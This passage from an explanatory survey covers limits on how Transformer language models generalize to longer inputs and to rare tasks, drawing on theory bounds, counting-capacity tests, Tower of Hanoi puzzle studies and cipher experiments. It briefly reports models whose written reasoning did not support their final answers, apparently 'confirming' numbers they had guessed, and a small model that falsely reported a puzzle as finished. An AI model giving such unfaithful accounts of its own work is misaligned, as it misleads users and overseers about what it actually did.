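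Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the interval at which position encodings repeat, |Σ| is the vocabulary size, and τ is the distance over which relative position matters. With 16 bits, the first quantity is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5. These are upper limits, and Izzo and colleagues point out that much shorter examples may be enough.

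The bounds cover only models with one or two layers and, in their basic form, assume that the model is accurate on all short inputs. A version that bounds average error also requires short and long inputs to be statistically alike. If some tokens occur only in long inputs, no amount of training on short inputs can guarantee success on long ones. Testers should therefore avoid changing a text's length and content at the same time.

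The theory also predicts that errors on suitable tasks should level off as inputs get longer, and at a lower level for models trained on longer examples. Small Transformers behaved this way on all three kinds of task that Izzo and colleagues tried.

#### No general formula for a safe length

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general, given only a limit on the program's size. This holds even for programs equivalent to two-layer Transformers that don't round numbers inside attention. A sufficient length exists for each program size, but it grows with size faster than any computable function.

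The proof turns equations into strings. For example, a C-RASP program can accept only strings that encode a correct multiplication. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string has two x's followed by three blocks, each with two z's and one y, plus some marker symbols. By combining such pieces, Yang and colleagues built programs that accept a string only if an equation has a whole-number solution. With a formula for a sufficient length, an algorithm could check all strings up to that length and decide whether any given equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

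This doesn't contradict the two-layer bound from Izzo and colleagues, because that bound is for models that must respond smoothly to small changes, and Yang and colleagues' programs can switch abruptly.

If a Transformer also rounds inside attention, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential in the size of the model. One example is a model that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^p a's. With p = 20, the model rejects every string with fewer than 1,048,576 a's, so no test on strings shorter than that could distinguish it from a model that rejects everything.

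These results assume a learner that is given every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly, so ordinary training should be no easier. But they concern the worst case over all programs of a given size, and a particular task may need only short examples. They rule out a general rule for certifying a model at every length by testing it up to some limit.

#### A few long strings or many short ones

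Real training sets contain only a sample of possible strings, so Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied the number and length of training examples together in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They assumed that the Transformers round every number and have no position encodings. Their main learning algorithm tries random weights until it finds some that fit all the training examples.

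As a trained model and the correct solution read the same random string, the comparison between them moves through at most C one-way stages. By the last stage, the string has either exposed a disagreement or can no longer do so. Each new token moves the comparison forward with a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the number of different tokens. The chance that a string of K tokens gets to the end is therefore at least:

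a(K) = P(at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s)

Henry and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error rate on random strings of any greater length is at most a constant divided by N × a(K), where N is the number of training strings. For s = 2 and C = 10, the formula gives these relative requirements for the same guarantee:

| Length of training strings | a(K) | Strings needed | Tokens needed |
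|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 0.979 | 1.02 | 31 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 40 |

Increasing the string length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed for a guarantee by a factor of about 600. Extra length beyond 30 helps little, and below 10 no number of strings gives a guarantee.

Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary Transformers on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every symbol of an alphabet has appeared, and tested them on strings five times longer than those in training. As predicted, training on longer strings often sharply reduced the number of strings needed. This also fits the multiplication experiment in which adding a few very long numbers to the training data was enough.

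A tester who knows the training data should therefore check how many long examples it contains, not just its total size. But the guarantee covers average error on random strings, so a model could satisfy it and still fail on every carry cascade.

### Chain of thought and looped Transformers

Hahn's limit applies to models that answer immediately. Other theorists proved that a Transformer can carry out any computation a computer can (that is, it is Turing-complete) if it can write an unlimited number of intermediate steps.

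With a chain of thought, for example, the model can compute parity by writing down after each bit whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so flipping a bit reverses the next result instead of shifting an average by 1/n. But the model still has to find the right bit at every step as the text grows, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Training may also fail to produce a procedure that works at new lengths, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found with running totals.

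A looped or recurrent-depth Transformer passes its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. It can do more computation on longer problems without extra weights or written steps, so the assumption of a fixed number of layers no longer holds.

Looping may also help a model learn rare patterns. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained two toy models on artificial sequences, one that looped a single layer three times and one that made a single pass. On the least probable 40% of sequences, the looped model's accuracy rose from 44.65% to 54.72% late in training, while the single-pass model's accuracy stalled. They conjecture that looping makes better weights easier to reach. The looped model did about three times as much computation, which could explain some of the gain.

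Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied how looped models fail. In their main task, a model gets a starting point in a network of facts and a list of relations to follow in order. They trained two designs on inputs of up to 12 tokens, showing them only the final answers. One design stored its current place in the network of facts at a fixed position in the text and moved its attention to the next relation on each loop. It still found every intermediate result on 15-token inputs.

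On 30-token inputs, the model got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced its stored state with the state from a matching 20-token input, accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6%. The model could still apply the relations, but its stored state had deteriorated. In the other design, confidence in the correct intermediate result fell from 0.982 at step 5 to 0.713 at step 16. Neither design reliably recovered from errors. Even a small error rate per step therefore makes long chains fail, as with repeated flip-flop reads, and they fail sooner if the rate rises along the way.

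Correct answers at new lengths can also be misleading. In another task, the models repeatedly multiplied a number by a given value, added 1 and kept the remainder after dividing by a fixed number M. With M = 50 and a multiplier of 10, both 3 and 8 lead to 31, so the later steps no longer depend on which number came before. One of the designs handled longer chains for all five composite values of M but for only one of the three primes. With M = 50, it often gave correct final answers even though the researchers could barely detect the early intermediate results inside it.

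A long chain is therefore a weak test if its early steps stop affecting the answer. Testers can avoid this by using steps that never merge two different states, such as swapping items in a list. The models in these experiments were very small, with three shared layers, so the lengths at which they failed don't carry over to larger looped models.

### What theory cannot say about a commercial model

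None of these theorems predicts the length at which a particular commercial model will fail. Hahn's limit applies to strings of unlimited length, but every commercial model has a maximum input length, and a large enough Transformer could solve parity perfectly up to that maximum. The bounds on training length give lengths that would be sufficient, often with enormous constants. Henry and colleagues say that their bounds predict how requirements grow, not realistic numbers for a specific model.

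The proofs also leave out how developers train models. A learner that tries random weights until the data fits is a rough substitute for gradient descent, and nobody has a comparable theory of pre-training on web text followed by reinforcement learning. Unlike parity, summarizing a contract has no exact definition, so nobody can write a C-RASP program for it, and the theory can't classify it as easy or hard to extend to new lengths.

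A commercial model that can run code may also avoid a limit altogether. It can count the 1s in a string with a one-line program, so its success depends on whether it runs one. For a model without tools, the attention calculation still requires the score advantage g, which varies between heads and inputs, and only someone with access to the model's internals can measure it. Outsiders usually don't know how long the longest training examples were either, so they have to run a released model on longer and longer inputs to find out where it starts to fail.

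## Pushing released models to extreme lengths and sizes

The simplest way to find where a released model starts to fail is to keep the task the same and raise one number, such as the length of a list or the number of disks in a puzzle. The tester then reports the size at which the model fails, rather than an average score. That size depends on what the tester counts as failure, and it is informative only if the number controls the difficulty.

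### Counting identical letters

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models how many times "a" occurs in sequences such as "a, a, a, a". The first sequence had one "a", the next had two, and so on. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single integer, and only the exact number counted as correct. If a model could switch reasoning on and off, Dai and Fan tested both settings, which gave 296 measurements in total.

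The items are identical so that the model can't use any of them as a landmark. In a list of names, a model could record that Maria was number 40 and continue from there, but in a row of identical letters, a running count of 40 doesn't show which letter was the fortieth.

### Why the first wrong answer is not the limit

The length at which a model first gives a wrong answer is an unreliable measure of its limit, because models make isolated slips. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first error. The first error also depends on how many lengths the tester tries, because testing additional lengths can move it earlier but never later. When Dai and Fan dropped most of the lengths from their data, the first error came 12 items later on average.

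They instead define counting capacity as the length beyond which the exact answer stops being the majority reply. Their method assumes that a model is right at one rate, p₁, up to some length and at a lower rate, p₂, beyond it. For each possible cut after the first k of n lengths, it calculates how well two rates explain the results:

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

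Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of correct answers before and after the cut, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding shares of answers that are correct. The capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ, provided p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Without that condition, the method might place the boundary where accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

Suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 10, except at 6, and wrong at lengths 11 to 15. A cut after 10 gives ℓ = −3.25, and a cut just before 6 gives ℓ = −6.73. The results are about 32 times as likely under the first cut, so the capacity is 10. The method accepts a boundary only if using two rates instead of one raises ℓ by more than ln n. Here the increase is 6.84 and ln 15 is 2.71, so the boundary is accepted.

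### How far the models got

Some models used up their output allowance before the test found a limit. All the others lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. The median model failed after using 0.045% of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. These are some of the capacities:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
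| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Newer models often have lower capacities than their predecessors. Claude Opus's capacity fell by more than three quarters between versions 4.6 and 4.8, and outsiders can't tell whether a change in design, training or tokens caused the drop.

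Context windows have grown much faster than models' capacity to count what is in a text. Between models released in 2023 and those released in 2026, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold, from 35 to 56, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. The 2023 group contains only four models, but context windows have also grown faster since 2024, by about eightfold, while median capacity has about doubled, from 27 to 56.

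The failure is abrupt. Claude Fable 5, for example, has a capacity of 317. When Dai and Fan pooled five repeat tests around that limit, its accuracy was at least 80% at 313 items but 20% or less by 345. If a model had the same small, independent chance of miscounting each item, the sequence would have to become about seven times as long for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20% (ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.2).

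Many of the wrong answers are off by a round number, and others are round numbers. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on sequences of up to 479 items, although its capacity for the full number is about 350. It seems to keep track of the last digit but lose a hundred. The same error appeared when the model wrote its answer in words, so writing out the digits doesn't cause it, but it could still arise in the reasoning before the answer.

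### Changing the symbol or separator

A model with a general counting rule should count any symbol equally well. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) separated them. Llama 4 Maverick counted to 55 with "a" but only to 5 with "aa".

These differences could make the measurement arbitrary, so Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator. The choice of model explained 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the choice of combination explained only 6%. The rest came from chance and effects specific to one model. In a group of six models with more similar capacities, the choice of model explained 39% and the combination 30%. Repeated tests of one model can also differ by 20% to 30%. A capacity of 300 is therefore clearly better than one of 50, but a difference between 90 and 100 means little.

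The six models did worse on mixed sequences than on long runs of one letter. When the target item was scattered among others, they gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well in uniform sequences. The rarity of long single-letter runs in ordinary text may therefore not fully explain the failures.

### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan could confirm that switching reasoning off had worked in 77 models. Among these, the median change in capacity from switching reasoning on was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

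A cap of 8,192 output tokens could have hidden a benefit, because 16 of the reasoning models ran out of tokens before the test found the limit of their capacity. Quadrupling the cap for those models raised the median gain from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still had no definite limit, so their true capacities may be higher.

Dai and Fan found that in 434 of 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers, the final number didn't follow from the written steps. Some models gave a number before counting and then "confirmed" it. Others copied or numbered the items and counted their own copy, which could be the wrong length. One model numbered up to 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so these texts may not reflect everything the models did.

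Reasoning does help when a model can match its notes to parts of the input. In one test, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Turning on reasoning raised the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could handle, by a median factor of 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at around 90 letters but could follow a chain of about 300 links between words, so length alone doesn't explain the counting failures.

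### Signs of the count inside the models

Dai and Fan looked for the count in the internal vectors of the same six models, whose weights are public, by fitting a weighted sum of each vector's numbers to the true count. Within a model's capacity, this sum tracked the count well in every layer they examined. Beyond that capacity, no layer reliably gave the exact count any more. In the earliest layer examined, the sum still rose as the sequence got longer, though more slowly, while in the last layer it fell.

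The researchers also replaced the vectors for the last few items of one sequence with those from another. If these vectors store a running total, the models should continue from the other sequence's count. The smallest model continued from exactly that count in 10 of 13 cases, but two others did so in fewer than half. At least some models therefore keep something like a running total, although it doesn't stay accurate for long.

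Other studies also suggest that models have information about the count that they fail to use. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra could recover the count from the internal vectors of two models with around 30 billion weights, even when the models answered incorrectly. But the vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low ones, which would make them easier to confuse. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* describes a similar failure for single-digit counts. The models computed the right count, but the weights that turn the final vector into token probabilities didn't extract it. Adjusting those weights raised accuracy by up to 80%. Errors on such small counts may have a different cause from the collapse at 50 or 300 items.

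### From "counting on fingers" to a hypothesis

The first version of the study, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, drew much stronger conclusions. It covered 126 model variants and allowed an average error of up to 5% of the sequence length, so an answer of 97 for 100 items could still count towards a pass. It concluded that models have a finite set of internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and can't reliably follow even simple rules.

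In the later version, Dai and Fan present counting as a possible test of what they call task modeling, which means keeping an internal summary that changes at every step and that no single piece of text records. They say they haven't shown that an agent needs to count well to do long tasks, or that counting well would be enough.

Repeating the experiments weakened one of Dai and Fan's main arguments. In the first version, GPT-5.4-mini made more counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question, and they inferred that both tasks compete for the same limited resource. For the later version, they gave two models several kinds of second task. In single runs, applying a rule to a row of digits appeared to cut counting capacity by 36% in one model and 28% in the other. Over five runs of each test, neither loss was larger than the loss from the control tasks. In each model,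 only one kind of second task still had a larger effect than the controls, and in one of the models that difference could be chance.

### Adding disks to a puzzle

The best-known dispute over tests of this kind concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, the 2025 study by Apple researchers. Its four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a line, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They ran each model 25 times at every puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and used a simulator to check every move.

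On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for all the models. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

The study also plots accuracy against the number of disks, which makes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi look more sudden than it was. If every move had the same chance of error, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% as the number of moves grew sevenfold. That takes fewer than three extra disks, because each one roughly doubles the number of moves. A small, steady error rate could therefore produce a steep drop on the graph. Lawsen makes a similar argument about errors in single tokens.

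A steady error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. With ten disks it made its first mistake at around move 100, and with twelve, before move 50. A model with a 1% error rate per move would make its first mistake at around move 100 on average, but it would solve only 73% of 31-move puzzles. Claude apparently made more errors per move on larger puzzles, even near the start.

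Apple's researchers also gave the models the solution procedure, so they only had to carry it out. This made almost no difference on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The researchers treat this result as evidence of a limit on reasoning. The result also supports part of Lawsen's case, because it suggests that the models struggled to execute hundreds of moves rather than to work out the method.

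In one such failure described in *BeyondBench*, Qwen3-4B, a small model, got the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle right. At move 23 it tried to put disk 5 onto disk 3, which is illegal. It kept listing moves without correcting the error, and at move 63 it reported that it had finished. The puzzle takes 127 moves, and 63 is the correct number for six disks.

The models failed much sooner on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made only about four valid moves, even on a solvable version that takes 11. Apple's researchers suggest that larger versions of this puzzle may be scarce on the web, so the models had seen few in training. They didn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to compare move counts across puzzles.

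### Later models and models with tools

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did much better on solvable river crossings but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns at that puzzle, each proposing the next few moves. This made performance worse, and problems started at four disks. In most runs the copies made only legal moves but moved disks back and forth without finishing. These results come from only ten runs per size, and all the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where current models fail.

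Tools can change the result much more, as Lawsen's few trials with programs suggest. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained recurrent models to use simple tools on several tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. In one task, the models worked through a network of variables and could use a search tool to find every mention of a variable in the text. They solved networks of 1,000 variables, far larger than those in training.

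*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, supports the Apple study but grants that many people also fail with eight disks. It responds that people invented computers to handle large, tedious problems, but that is also a reason to let a language model use a computer.

### Does the limit matter if a model can run code?

A model with a code tool can count a million letters exactly, so a limit of 50 without the tool may not matter in practice. Apple's researchers compare using a tool to using software in a calculus exam, which would produce the right answer without showing whether the student understands the method. This justifies banning tools in a test of reasoning, but it doesn't help a user who only wants to know whether the final answer will be right.

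Dai and Fan give a more practical reply: before a tool can count a sequence, the model has to pass it the sequence, often by copying the text. They told two models to copy a row of identical letters into a tool call, with no counting involved. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 letters exactly, then began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 exactly, then began to repeat material, adding up to 475 extra letters. A program that received one of these faulty copies would count it correctly but return the wrong total for the original row, with no error message.

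Engineers can avoid this problem by letting the model pass the tool a reference to the original data, such as a file name. The objection therefore holds for data that a tool can read directly, but not for repetitive data that the model itself must reproduce.

Another reply is that a model can't hand some running state to a tool because nobody has written it down. Dai and Fan give the example of a research hypothesis that depends on every result so far, including the failures. This is not entirely convincing, because experiments have names and dates, so a model could keep notes on them. Reasoning helps a great deal when notes can refer to something in the text, as in the object-tracking test. Most real work probably resembles that test more than a row of identical letters.

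The best evidence that counting capacity is connected to real work is its correlation with time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR of how long a task a model can complete. Among 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after adjusting for general capability. It remained statistically significant after correcting for the 66 benchmarks that Dai and Fan compared. But adding counting capacity to a general capability score did not clearly improve predictions of time horizon.

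It is also unclear why silent counting should matter for agents that can take notes. Dai and Fan suggest that an agent may have to reread its notes and combine them in a single pass at each step, so its internal capacity would limit how many notes it can use. They propose varying the length of the notes to test this. Until someone runs that test, counting capacity is better evidence about copying and tallying repetitive data than about long tasks in general.

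The test can also check which model a company is really providing, because a model's capacity and wrong answers are distinctive enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered access to models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. They got nearly identical answers from all eight Claude names they tested, although the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The GPT and Grok names matched one small OpenAI model. The operator then confirmed using one model for all the Claude names and another for the rest.

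## Rare words, unlikely answers and unfamiliar tasks

Tests such as counting letters and moving disks get harder as the numbers grow. Other tests use short inputs that are unusual because they involve a rare word, an improbable answer or a familiar task with one detail changed. A tester can attribute a failure to rarity only after ruling out that the unusual version is harder in itself or that its wording misled the model.

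### Three predictions

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict where language models fail from the job they learn in pre-training, which is to guess the next word of Internet text. They expected traces of that job even in tasks that involve no guessing, and made three predictions:

- Models do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of equal complexity.
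- Models do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if only one answer is possible.
- Models do better when the input is probable text, but this effect is weaker.

The first prediction reflects practice, since a model sees more examples of common tasks. The second follows from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a task has only one possible answer, the first factor on the right should be zero for every other output, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so wrong answers keep some probability. Suppose the first factor is 10 times as large for the correct word as for a similar one, but the similar word is 100 times as likely to appear in that sentence. The wrong word then ends up 10 times as likely as the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble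 this calculation, not that models perform it.

They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and asked for answers without any special prompting. Better prompts would have raised the scores. But they predicted only that one task would be harder than another, so they needed only to prompt for both in the same way.

### One sentence in two ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". With a shift of 2, it becomes "Ygnn". To decode either word, you move each letter back by the same number of places, so the J in "Jryy" and the Y in "Ygnn" both become W. The procedure is the same for both shifts, but the smaller one takes less counting.

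People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, which makes it about 60 times as common as rot-2 in Internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from rot-13, but it decoded the rot-2 version as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

On 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also common in text, because 1 is the obvious example and Julius Caesar used 3. Difficulty can't easily explain why a model does well with shifts of 1 and 3 but not with 2.

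Frequency doesn't fully explain how well GPT-4 handles shift ciphers. Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places, was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

### Checking that the rare task isn't harder

The other tasks also came in a common and a rare version. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

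| Task | Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Calculating | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Writing in a secret language | Pig Latin | 39% | "Boar Etruscan" | 13% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay". Boar Etruscan, which the researchers invented, does the same but adds "-uv".

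The versions in a pair might not be equally hard. For example, a model reads tokens rather than letters, so it might have trouble finding the second letter of a word. This is unlikely, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. In the calculation, the two formulas give different answers for the same x, and one set of answers might be more probable as text. The researchers therefore ran a second version with different inputs and identical answers, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%. The model may still have remembered pairs of temperatures instead of calculating. That would also be an effect of frequency, but of particular numbers rather than the formula.

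Sorting numbers serves as a control for the difficulty of reversing an order. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. When the order was reversed, GPT-4's accuracy fell 48 percentage points with words but only 2 with numbers (from 82% to 80%). If reversing is equally hard in both cases, rarity accounts for about 46 points of the drop with words.

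The most convincing comparison uses variants of Pig Latin that differ only in what they add to words starting with a vowel. There is no obvious reason why adding "hay" should be harder than adding "way". In a large text collection, the researchers found 68 uses of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. Frequency had no clear effect when the model translated back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

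### Unlikely answers

To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the answer. They started with the 100 news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then used software to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of the altered sentences, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

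| Task for GPT-4 | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |

The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding sentences in rot-13 fell from 21% on probable sentences to 11% on improbable ones.

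The theory also predicts which mistakes a model will make. The researchers changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" When GPT-4 decoded this sentence from rot-13, it wrote "own" (encoded as "bja") instead of "owl" ("bjy"). Across these sentences, both models produced the plausible original more often than the correct answer. If the altered sentences were only harder to decode, the errors should have varied instead of favoring the original sentences.

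With a rare shift of 10, GPT-4's answers were sometimes unrelated to the message. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This also fits Bayes' rule, because a model that can barely decode the input must rely mostly on what is probable in general.

Other errors came from the wording of the prompt. A model decoded a rot-2 message that began "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered". "Decryption" is a less common word than "decision", so a preference for common text can't explain the change. The instructions were about ciphers, and that topic affected the answer. An accuracy score counts both kinds of error the same way, so telling them apart requires reading the wrong answers.

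Part of the gap in the table may arise because context helps a model read ordinary sentences but not shuffled ones. A model that misreads 1% of letters would get a 50-letter sentence entirely right about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If context let it correct nine out of ten of those errors, the figure would be 95%. Relying on context can also turn "owl" into "own", but it corrects typos too, so whether it is a fault depends on what the model is used for.

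The same effect appears with numbers. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. To separate the frequency of a number from its size, the researchers picked numbers that occur at least twice as often in text as the two numbers on either side. Accuracy was much higher for the frequent numbers than for their neighbours, although both groups had the same average size. A preference for common numbers may also have contributed to the round-number errors in Dai and Fan's counting tests.

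### A reasoning model on the same tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well on shuffled nonsense as GPT-4 had done on ordinary sentences, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

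The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared with o1. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were probable, but did better with 13 when the answers were improbable.

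The length of o1's chain of thought was another clue. OpenAI hid the text but disclosed the number of tokens. The model used far more tokens for second-letter than for first-letter acronyms, although it got nearly all of both right. The same happened with the two ciphers, but not with the other three pairs of tasks.

The original test data had been online since 2023, so o1 may have seen it in training. That could have helped o1 on the original rare tasks but can't explain the remaining gaps on the harder ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for probable text may arise while the model writes its reasoning or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They also suggest adding a component that runs Python code, which could decode any shift equally well.

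The o1 preview dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. Even a perfect score from a newer model wouldn't show that the effect is gone. To find out, a tester would have to make the tasks harder again or compare how much reasoning the model does on them.

### Rare words

The researchers in these studies had to estimate frequencies from samples of web text. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) could count them exactly. They tested 16 small models from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. Half had trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million.

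Their main test, WordSwap, takes two words that are equally frequent in the training text. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes a sentence for each, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping the two words produces two wrong sentences. The small model passes if it gives the right sentences a higher probability than the wrong ones.

Each word appears in one right and one wrong sentence, so a general preference for either word can't raise a model's accuracy. When the researchers removed this control by using single pairs of sentences instead of sets of four, the link between frequency and accuracy became much weaker on the grammar tests and in some cases reversed.

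A second control excluded items in which a word occurs only once in the training text, in a sentence that gives no hint of its meaning. The researchers showed Llama a sentence from the training text with the word replaced by the made-up word "blick", then asked which of the two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if Llama answered correctly for both words and with the options in either order. One example was therefore enough to solve every remaining item, at least for a large model.

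This is how far average accuracy fell between the most frequent and the rarest words:

| Test | What the model must recognise | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | A word that fits the meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| InflectionSwap | The right form, such as "sleep" or "sleeping" | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| AgreementSwap | Agreement, as in "the archivists take" | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

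Even for words that occurred only once, accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. The models also differed more on rare words. Among those trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst WordSwap scores was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent. A test limited to common words would miss most of that difference.

Even when a rare word occurred equally often in both collections, it was easier for the models trained on the larger one, probably because they knew more about the surrounding words. Accuracy on the rarest words also rose by about five points on average when the researchers put a training sentence containing the word in front of the test sentence, so the models evidently hadn't retained everything that sentence revealed when they saw it in training.

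What counts as rare also depends on how a model splits up text. Some models that Algayres and colleagues trained to read single characters lost little accuracy on the grammar of rare words. An ending such as "-ed" is common even on rare verbs. A model that treated every word as one token could only guess at the meaning of words it had seen only once in 100 million words.

The controls don't remove every difference between common and rare words. "Innervated" is more technical than "put", and a small model might make more errors with it even after equal exposure. Planting invented words in the training text would isolate the effect of frequency, because a tester could show one model the same word ten times and another model a thousand times.

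### Where the missing probability goes

LeBrun and colleagues, who found that models give rare sentences too little probability, also looked for where the missing probability went. For each sentence x in their artificial language, they measured the error:

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

Here p_L is the true probability and p_M is the trained model's estimate. An error of −3 means the estimate is about 20 times too low.

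Because probabilities must add up to 1, a model that assigns too little to some sentences must assign too much to other text. The excess did not go to common sentences. The researchers then made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. Even after training on 30 million sentences, the model assigned too much probability to heavily damaged text. Among sentences with the same true probability, it underrated unusual but well-formed ones and overrated garbled ones.

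This comparison holds rarity constant, so rarity alone can't explain the errors. The model is also worse at distinguishing strange sentences from broken ones than the training data would allow. LSTMs made the same kind of error, whereas the flip-flop errors were specific to Transformers. However, the artificial language came from a Transformer, and real English probably has more structure.

The preference for probable answers reported in *Embers of Autoregression* can arise without any such distortion. A model with perfectly accurate probabilities for English would still choose "own" over "owl" if it couldn't read the cipher properly. Overrating garbled text should even help a model slightly when the correct answer is a shuffled sentence.

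### Familiar problems with one rule changed

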